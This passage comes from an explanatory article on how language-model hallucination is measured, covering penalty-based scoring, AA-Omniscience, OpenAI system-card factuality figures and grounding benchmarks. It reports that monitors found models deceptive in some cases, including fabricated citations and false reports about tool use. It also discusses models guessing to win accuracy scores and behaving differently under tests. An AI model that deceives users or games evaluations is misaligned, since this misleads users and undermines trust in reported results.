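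The bound doesn't cover facts that the training text repeats, such as national capitals, and models rarely get those wrong. Invented references are among the best-documented hallucinations, but they are harder to explain, because authors and journals mention published work repeatedly and few titles should appear only once. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and suggest that a neural network also stores titles less reliably than a database. That is plausible, but it means their theory of rare facts doesn't account for the invented citations that Roberto Mata's lawyers were fined for.

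### The price at which guessing stops paying

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when asked about birthdays missing from its training data. According to Kalai and colleagues, accuracy scores discourage developers from training models this way, because only a guess can earn a point.

The team looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. WildBench has a model grade answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale. An answer that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a partly hallucinated answer.

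The remedy, long used in school exams, is to deduct points for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, a model that is right with probability p has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L from answering. This is above zero only when p > L/(1 + L). The tester can therefore make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t by setting L = t/(1 − t).

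For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive. The table shows the SimpleQA results above rescored with four penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty L | Answer only if confidence exceeds | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
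|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 22 | 24 |
| 1 (net score) | 50% | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −212 | −651 |

A program that always replied "I don't know" would score 0 in every row, higher than both models in all but the first. But neither model was told that wrong answers would lose points, so penalizing them for guessing is a little unfair.

### Stating the penalty in the question

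Kalai and colleagues propose to deal with this by telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. They suggested the idea in 2025 as "explicit confidence targets". The Nature version calls it an "open rubric" and adds experiments. The tester writes the scoring rule into the question, for example by saying that abstaining earns 75% credit. A model can then guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, as students do. Testers could add such a rule to the tests they already use, so they wouldn't need a separate hallucination benchmark.

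The team reran SimpleQA on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini to test the effect of the instruction. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. (GPT-5-mini's shares differ from those in OpenAI's table, perhaps because the team ran it through an outside service at default settings.) When the team told both models in the prompt that only correct answers counted and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, which reversed their ranking by accuracy.

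GPT-5-mini had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered wrongly. When it guessed more often, it attempted about 62 more questions per 100 and gained about 6 correct answers, so fewer than one in ten of the extra guesses were right.

In a second experiment, the team tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers a question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. Each cell gives the score without the safeguard, then with it, in points per 100 questions.

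| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The first column shows why a company that competes on accuracy might leave out the safeguard. The safeguard reduces wrong answers but also lowers every model's accuracy, by 13 points for Grok 4. When the rule is stated, the safeguard raises every score.

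The gains in the third column, though, come from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when wrong answers carry no penalty, so for that condition the team changed the safeguard and had the model pick the better of its two answers. A developer could use that procedure on an ordinary accuracy test too. The second column also shows that a plain penalty, which the model is not told about, was already enough to favour the safeguard.

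The instruction alone still helped, raising GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 before any double-checking. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without double-checking because they were too confident to follow the rule, even though the prompt stated the penalty.

### Objections to the argument

Kalai and colleagues argue that greater accuracy alone will not eliminate hallucination, because some questions have no available answer, however large the model or good its search engine. They consider hallucination avoidable, however, because a model can always abstain. Abstaining does not require a very capable model. A small model with no ability in Māori can output "I don't know" when asked a question in Māori, whereas a model with some ability has to estimate its confidence in each answer.

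Another objection is that testers could just publish more hallucination benchmarks. The paper's answer is that a few such tests would have little influence alongside the hundreds that reward guessing, so it proposes changing the main tests. The evidence that developers respond to benchmarks in this way is indirect. The experiments show that accuracy scores would penalise a cautious developer, but not that any developer dropped a safeguard for that reason. Benchmarks may encourage developers to favour guessing, but they evidently don't force them to, since OpenAI itself released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA, while nearly all the popular benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. The argument also suits OpenAI, because it shifts some of the blame from the companies that train the models to the people who write the tests.

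Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics are artificial. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers, so a model could learn to obey stated penalties and still guess in ordinary conversation. They also see a use for tests without a stated rule, where the model has to judge how serious an error would be. For example, a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. Scoring such tests requires someone to put a number on each harm, which the stated rule was meant to avoid.

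The three categories are also too crude for hedged replies. "I would guess 1912" is neither a flat answer nor an abstention, and the paper leaves the scoring of such replies to later work.

### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis released its own test with a penalty for wrong answers in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) created 6,000 new questions for *AA-Omniscience*, whereas Google had reused SimpleQA's questions in SimpleQA Verified. The new questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities, which the team chose because people increasingly use language models for work in these fields.

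An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and revised or removed those that were ambiguous or depended on a particular document. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about the exact date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. The team also tested the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set hard. As with SimpleQA, the scores therefore overstate how often a model errs on everyday questions.

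Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. This is close to an open rubric, but it doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer. Answering raises a model's expected score on the index whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right, but a cautious model might answer only when it is 90% confident.

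A grading model puts each response into one of four classes. Asked for the heating value of a type of coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, a model that says 24.8 is correct, one that says 25 is partially correct and one that says 28.0 is incorrect. A model that says it isn't certain has not attempted the question. With c, p, i and a as the numbers in these four classes, the two main measures are

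- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index is a net score from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the wrong-when-not-correct rate from earlier sections, except that the denominator also includes partially correct answers. Rounding an uncertain figure can therefore lower a model's rate if the answer is graded partially correct instead of wrong.

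At launch, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4. A model that abstained every time would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation. They say this hardly matters in practice because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

Artificial Analysis reported in its launch post for *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest, which the post gives as 28% in one place and 26% in another. The paper gives 26%, with an accuracy of 16%. Those figures imply that Haiku got about 22% of all questions wrong, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones despite having the lowest hallucination rate.

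### What GPT-5.5's 86% means

The company's measure attracted wide attention in April 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy the company had recorded, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were 36% and 50%.

GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining questions, or 37% of the total, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 6%. Its index should then be 57 − 37 = 20, which matches the score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard that spring.

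Some writers took the 86% for a share of all answers. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* said that the model produced 1.51 false answers for every correct one. That number is 86 divided by 57, but the two percentages have different denominators. The real ratio is 37 false answers to 57 correct ones, or about 0.65. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article about the company's wider set of tests, defined the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. The article concerned a model with 54% accuracy and an 88% rate, so under that definition its correct and wrong answers would add up to an impossible 142% of the total.

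GPT-5.5 guessed a great deal. Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a hallucination rate of 50% and an index of 33, which imply that it got about 55% of answers right and 22% wrong. Per 100 questions, GPT-5.5 gave about 2 more correct answers than Gemini and 15 more wrong ones. The comparison between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini showed the same pattern, though those models have far less factual knowledge.

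The table shows results on the original 6,000 questions. The shares of wrong answers, the index values for Haiku and GPT-5, and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.1 are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
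| GPT-5 (high) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Sept 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% | 43 |

GPT-5.5 has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5, but it gave a quarter fewer wrong answers because it answered more questions correctly. Haiku and Fable 5.1 got nearly the same share of questions wrong, but Fable's hallucination rate is almost three times as high. For a company choosing a model to answer staff questions, the fifth column is more useful than the fourth.

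### Later models and a new version of the test

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Artificial Analysis listed Astra's index as 44 and 43 at two lower effort settings. If the index at maximum effort was also about 43, Astra got roughly 62% of answers right and 19% wrong, and Sol got 58% right and 39% wrong. On that estimate, the company was justified in saying that Astra hallucinates half as much, by both hallucination rate and number of false answers.

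OpenAI reported a far lower hallucination rate for Astra, but it used a different measure, so its figures can't be compared with 92% and 51%. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% on launch day as the company revised its announcement. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra's improvement over Sol changed from threefold to nearly fivefold.

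Differences of a point or two on the leaderboard mean little. Astra's 44 and Fable 5.1's 43 are within the margin of error for 6,000 questions, and scores have also changed without a new model. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave that model's index as 13 at release, but the leaderboard later showed 16. Jackson and colleagues found that repeated runs varied by less than half a point, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Scores on Artificial Analysis's combined Intelligence Index also rose slightly in August 2026, when the company upgraded some of the grading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

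In October Artificial Analysis revised the questions. It removed those that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong, and added new ones. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the resulting version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader instead of a Google model. The company warns that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Most models score lower on the new one.

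Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score (formerly called the index) of 67, which means it got about 12% of the questions wrong. Its predecessor scored 43 on the old set. Since the new set is harder for most models, Fable 5.2 is almost certainly an improvement, but the size of the improvement can't be calculated from these two scores. When the company compared 86 models on the published and private questions at the launch of version 1.1, the average scores differed by 0.2 points, so leaked questions weren't yet distorting the results.

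Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, wrote in the headline that it was the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. That is fair for these questions, because a 4% rate means that fewer than 4 in 100 answers were wrong, whatever the accuracy. But a low rate doesn't indicate knowledge. The very small LFM3-1.7B had the third-lowest rate, and in September another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the old questions, 1%.

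Whether Carbon or Fable 5.2 is more useful depends on how heavily errors are penalized. The net score subtracts one point per wrong answer, and Fable scores higher on it. With a three-point penalty, which corresponds to t = 0.75, Fable would score 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. Carbon would beat that if it got at least half of the questions right. Carbon ranked outside the top three on net score, which shows only that it got no more than about 65% right.

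Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, but instead of the net score it uses accuracy, which counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate, which counts for 5%. With this weighting, a model's score can fall when it answers more questions correctly and makes no new mistakes. A model with 79 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions, roughly Fable 5.2's results, gets 10 × 0.79 + 5 × (1 − 12/21) = 10.04 points. If it then correctly answers one of the questions on which it had abstained, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 to 12/20, and it gets 10.00 points. Its net score would rise by one point.

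### Net scores in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic had separated wrong answers from admissions of uncertainty since Claude 2.1, and it began reporting net scores in its system cards with Claude Opus 4.5. Kalai and colleagues cite the system card for the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, as their source for the term "net score". They consider the measure better than accuracy, but point out that its built-in confidence threshold of 50% won't suit every use.

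In section 6.5.1 of its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports a net score of 0.57 on closed-book questions. The new model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. A net score of 0.57 could mean 57% correct and none wrong, or 78% correct and 21% wrong, so the description of how the answers shifted is as informative as the score.

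Mythos 5.1, like o3 before it, moved toward answering more questions. Under a net score, that counts as progress if more than half of the added answers are right, but users for whom errors do more harm may disagree. Suppose that on a test of 100 questions, a new model answers 10 that the old one left blank, and gets 7 right and 3 wrong. Its net score rises by 4 points. If a hospital or law firm deducted three points for each error, the same change would lower the score by 2 points.

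## Error rates in real conversations, 2025 to 2026

SimpleQA, PersonQA and AA-Omniscience consist of short factual questions, which models usually answer from memory. ChatGPT's users also ask for explanations, advice and drafts, and the product can search the web. In August 2025, OpenAI began publishing error rates for prompts that resemble its users' real conversations. These came closer than any of its earlier figures to showing how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use. But over the following year, OpenAI changed the prompts, the definition of an error and the models it used for comparison, so the figures can't be read as a series.

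### How OpenAI checked GPT-5's answers

For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI tested its models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them browse the web. A grading model that could also browse then extracted the factual claims from each response and looked for major and minor errors. FActScore and SAFE had similarly checked long answers claim by claim, but on prompts written for research.

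OpenAI's claim-level rate includes both minor and major errors, while its response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one major error. The card's text gives only relative changes; for example, gpt-5-thinking's claim-level rate was 65% lower than o3's. The rates themselves are in OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. In the table, gpt-5-thinking is the reasoning model that succeeded o3, and gpt-5-main is the faster model that succeeded GPT-4o. The last column is an estimate from the claim-level rate and the number of correct claims.

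| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

A model can make fewer errors by saying less, so the number of correct claims also matters. gpt-5-thinking made 6% fewer correct claims per response than o3 but about 70% fewer wrong ones, so shorter answers explain little of its improvement. The result was less favourable for gpt-5-main, which made 13% fewer correct claims than GPT-4o and about 38% fewer wrong ones.

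The claim-level and response-level error rates for gpt-5-thinking are almost equal, even though an average response contains seven or eight claims, because the response-level rate of 4.8% leaves out minor errors. The other 95% of responses may therefore still contain minor errors. At about 0.34 wrong claims per response, as many as 34% of responses could contain an error of some size, and about 29% would if errors occurred independently.

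To validate the grader, OpenAI had people judge the claims it had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of them. A 25% disagreement rate is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that people had missed, much as Google had concluded about SAFE, but it didn't publish how often this happened. The check also couldn't detect errors in claims the grader had failed to extract.

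The comparison between models is more trustworthy than the rates themselves because the same grader checked every model's answers. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of true claims and caught every false one, the real rates would be about 1.5% for gpt-5-thinking and 10% for o3, a larger gap than OpenAI reported. If it instead missed half of all errors, both real rates would be double the published ones, and their ratio would stay the same.

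OpenAI also ran a test that outsiders could approximately repeat, since it used public prompts from LongFact and FActScore and OpenAI published the grading prompts. One copy of o3 listed the claims in each response, and another searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure, working in batches of ten. With browsing, gpt-5-thinking's error rate was 1% or lower on all three sets of prompts, according to the card's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

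The card thus contains three rates for one model: about 1% on these public prompts, 4.5% on prompts resembling real use, and 40% on SimpleQA without web access. The model's improvement over o3 was much smaller on SimpleQA, where o3's rate was 46%, than on the prompts resembling real use.

### GPT-5.2 and a break in the series

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 and described the measure in nearly the same words. OpenAI again used a grader with web access to check responses to representative prompts for claims with an error and responses with a major error. It judged GPT-5.2 Thinking to be "on par with" its predecessors or "slightly better".

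This time the rates appeared only in charts. Lyubimova's article on the website Aigazine gives figures for the test with browsing. A Mashable article, reposted by techboyis as *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), gives what it calls average hallucination rates without browsing.

| Model | Claims with an error, browsing | Responses with a major error, browsing | Rate reported by Mashable, no browsing |
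|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% | 10.9% |

These readings are second-hand, but OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), supports some of them. It reports that 91.2% of GPT-5.1's answers with search and 87.3% of those without it had no errors. That leaves 8.8% and 12.7% with errors, which matches the table, so Mashable's "average hallucination rate" is almost certainly a response-level rate. The match also suggests that "without errors" in the post meant without *major* errors, since the card's response-level measure counted only those.

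OpenAI also presented the result more favourably in the launch post than in the card. It announced that responses with errors were 30% less common for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1. That was true with search, where the rate fell from 8.8% to 6.1%, but without search it fell only from 12.7% to 12.0%. The launch-post rates for GPT-5.2 differ slightly from the card's, perhaps because OpenAI ran that test at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-5.1 was also easy to beat with search on, because it did worse than GPT-5 by Lyubimova's figures. The card's rate for GPT-5.2 was about a fifth lower than the rate for GPT-5.

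The larger problem is that the December figures for GPT-5 Thinking don't match those in the August card, which put the claim-level rate at 4.5% and the response-level rate at 4.8%. If Lyubimova read the December charts correctly, the claim-level rate had fallen to 1.1% and the response-level rate had risen to 7.3%. A model update alone is unlikely to have moved the rates in opposite directions, so the prompts or the grading probably changed too. OpenAI's section on hallucination doesn't mention the earlier figures.

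Dividing answers more finely could explain the lower claim-level rate. If responses average 0.34 wrong claims, the error rate is 4.5% when the grader divides them into an average of 7.5 claims each, but 1.1% when the grader divides the same text into 31. Harder prompts, or counting more errors as major, could explain the higher response-level rate.

Joining the two cards into one trend gives the wrong answer. The claim-level rate appears to fall sixteenfold, from 12.7% for o3 to 0.8% for GPT-5.2. Comparing models only within each card gives a reduction of 2.8 times from o3 to GPT-5 and 1.4 times from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, or about fourfold altogether. For the response-level rate, joining the cards shows a smaller improvement than the within-card comparisons do, 3.8 times rather than 5.8. Multiplying the within-card ratios is still only a rough method, because a model's relative advantage can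 change with the prompts.

OpenAI also had a model sort the prompts by subject. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in all five areas OpenAI reported: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. Those rates appear to be per claim, so the chance of at least one error would be higher in a long document such as a legal memo, which makes many claims.

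### Harder prompts in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has no hallucination section among its safety evaluations. OpenAI reported on hallucination again in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026), the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), using prompts chosen because they were difficult or important. In the table, "flagged" means that users of earlier models had reported a factual error in the conversation.

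| Model | Prompts | Compared with | Reported change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | High-stakes | GPT-5.3 Instant | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | Flagged | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | Flagged | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Factuality-heavy, flagged, high-stakes | GPT-5.5 Instant | Roughly 60% lower on all three |
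| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | Factuality-heavy, flagged, high-stakes | GPT-5.5 Instant | Over 60% lower on high-stakes, roughly 30% on the others |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Flagged | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer |

The May figures come from Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. Like the gains OpenAI reported for GPT-4, they don't show how many errors remained.

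The two entries for GPT-5.6 Sol concern different versions of the model, so they don't conflict. OpenAI kept the July version in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work, and put the August version in ordinary ChatGPT. It compared the August version with GPT-5.5 Instant, the everyday chat model that version replaced, rather than with the reasoning model GPT-5.5. A programmer using Sol in Codex therefore couldn't rely on the 60% figure.

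In the August document, OpenAI described its primary set as prompts "representative of factuality-heavy ChatGPT production conversations". The high-stakes set consisted of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A response now counted as wrong if it contained any factual error, whereas in 2025 only a major error had counted. OpenAI wrote that the values did not reflect how common errors were in ChatGPT.

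Hard prompts let testers detect the same proportional improvement with far fewer claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.8%, a tester needs about 35,000 independent claims from each model. Detecting a fall from 40% to 32%, also a reduction of one-fifth, takes about 560. Hard prompts therefore help developers find out whether a new training method works, but they don't show users how often the product is wrong. OpenAI could have published results for both kinds of prompt, as it had for other behaviour.

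The GPT-5 system card includes an estimate of how much flattery had declined in a random sample of responses to real users. In December, OpenAI ran automatic monitors over large samples of traffic from pre-release tests of GPT-5.2 and reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive in 1.6% of cases, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception here included fabricated facts and citations, false reports about tools, and promises to work in the background. These figures aren't hallucination rates, because the category is too broad and the monitors relied on the model's reasoning, which may contain no sign of an honest mistake.

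In the July 2026 card, OpenAI came closer to measuring the error rate in ordinary use, with a method it calls deployment simulation. It took past ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed the use of their data, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last response in each, and had a model label the results, with fabricated facts as one of the categories. OpenAI described the overall rate of fabricated facts as very low, but warned that the labelling model was less precise on this category than on others. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way, the estimates typically differed from the rates in that model's real traffic by a factor of 1.5.

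### Conversations that users had flagged

The GPT-5.6 card in July and the GPT-6 Astra card in September used only the flagged conversations. OpenAI removed details that could identify the users and had each new model respond to the same conversations. It then calculated how often the response contained any factual error and how often it repeated the error the user had reported.

Suppose an earlier model gave the wrong year for a treaty and a user flagged it. A new model that gives the right year but invents a signatory makes an error on the first measure but not on the second. If it repeats the wrong year, it fails both. If it declines to answer, it passes both. OpenAI did not report a count of correct claims, which would show how much useful information the model left out.

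OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors. The improvement was largest at low reasoning settings, where the model spends little time before answering. OpenAI warned that error rates on these conversations should be "much higher than the true error rates in production."

That warning is sound because every conversation in the set had already produced an error. The set also leaves out the errors that users are least able to notice. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in the Avianca case, could not have flagged ChatGPT's invented decisions while he still believed they were real. A model could therefore improve on flagged conversations and still make plausible mistakes that nobody reports.

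The choice of conversations also affects the comparison with Sol. If many of the flagged errors came from Sol or a closely related model, the comparison would be biased against Sol, as OpenAI's 2023 tests may have been against GPT-3.5. OpenAI identified the source only as its "prior models".

Length can also distort the first measure in favour of shorter responses, which have fewer chances to contain an error. OpenAI corrected for length in the same card's health tests, where longer answers can earn more points. On the professional version of HealthBench, it deducted 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. It described no such adjustment for hallucinations.

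### Figures that changed after publication

OpenAI revised some results after publication and disclosed some revisions more clearly than others. The Astra card opens with a dated change log. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI reported in the log that it had corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because of a misconfigured test. The log doesn't include the old scores, so finding the size of the correction requires an archived copy of the card.

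OpenAI changed its launch post for Astra without leaving a record of the edits. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* in Fortune, traced the changes through snapshots in an internet archive. On launch day, OpenAI lowered Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2%. By the following evening, the rates for both Astra and Sol had returned to their original figures.

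An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that results on most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the test run. The spokesperson added that the company had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. A difference of a few points hardly matters for a score near 80%, but it could be as large as an entire hallucination rate of 2% or 4.2%. OpenAI could have addressed this by publishing a margin of error.

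Forlini quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who said that the card gave "barely any details" about the hallucination test, not even the number of test items. The article doesn't identify which of the card's two measures, if either, produced the 4.2%. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data and evaluation company, considered late changes normal because a model's settings are often still changing before launch. Chen wanted companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

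In the disallowed content sections of several of its system cards, OpenAI had already warned that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because graders, datasets and other details change over time. The same caution applies to hallucination, where the two sets of results for GPT-5 Thinking differed widely.

### News answers judged by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger test of everyday use and published the results in October 2025 as *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists, rather than a developer's grader, assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists came from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant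 separated opinion from fact.

The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems such as missing or misleading attributions in 31%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing.

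The 45% can include true answers that credit the wrong broadcaster, so it is not a hallucination rate. The 20% is closer to one, but it also includes outdated answers, such as one that named Francis as the current pope after his death. Bang and colleagues' definition would exclude many of these.

The 20% is close to the 20.6% of GPT-4o responses in which OpenAI's grader found a major error. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the journalists asked only about news and pooled four companies' products. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's figure for its older model wasn't implausibly high.

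The 20% is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's later claim of a hallucination rate below 1% for GPT-5.2 on current events. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's rate appears to be per claim, while the broadcasters' is per answer. The products also differed. The broadcasters tested consumer versions of the assistants in May and June 2025, before GPT-5, while OpenAI's figure is for a reasoning model with browsing.

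The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome, because AI assistants use their reporting and compete for their audiences. Many of the answers were also to a shared set of 30 questions, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. But the broadcasters put the same questions to four companies' products and judged the answers by the same criteria, which let them compare rival companies, whereas OpenAI tested only its own models.

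## Errors about documents, long conversations and completed work, 2025 to 2026

As people gave models longer documents, longer conversations and whole tasks to carry out, evaluators began to count errors about those too. A lawyer who uploads a contract needs answers that match it, and a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug needs to know whether it ran the tests it reports. Evaluators can't check either with questions about birthdays and awards.

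### Answers that must stick to a document

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's test of closed-domain hallucination. The model receives a long document and a request about it, and three judge models label its response. A response counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The unadjusted factuality score is the share of responses each judge labels accurate, averaged across the three judges. The team used several judges because models tend to favour their own outputs.

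This rule favours short answers because each added claim is another chance to fail, so the safest response would make almost no claims. For example, a model asked how two insurance plans in a brochure differ could reply that the brochure describes two plans, which is true but doesn't answer the question.

The judges therefore disqualify responses that don't properly address the request, even if the document supports every word. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a broader set of tests that includes a second version of FACTS Grounding, counts such responses as inaccurate. On Vectara's leaderboard, by contrast, a model that copied out each article would have received a perfect score.

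This makes the final score harder to cheat, but 100% minus the score is no longer a hallucination rate. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, model A gives 80 good ones and 20 with unsupported claims, while model B gives 80 good ones, 5 with unsupported claims and 15 evasive ones. Both get a final score of 80%, but their unadjusted scores are 80% and 95%. A company needs to compare the unadjusted scores if a made-up answer would harm it more than an unhelpful one.

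Google replaced the three judges with two different models in the second version and revised their instructions. A model's score could therefore change between versions even if its responses stayed the same.

### HalluHard and citations that don't support the claim

Whereas FACTS Grounding supplies the source, *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) requires models to recall or find their own. It has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions based on the conversation so far. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

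For the first three subjects, an automatic judge extracts cited claims, searches for each source and reads its full text, including PDFs. Google's earlier checker, SAFE, read only search-result snippets. A claim counts as hallucinated if the judge can't find the cited source or the source doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it describes a requirement that answers not change over time.

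Programmers rarely cite sources, so for coding the judge checks the whole response for packages or functions that don't exist. The table gives hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
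| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

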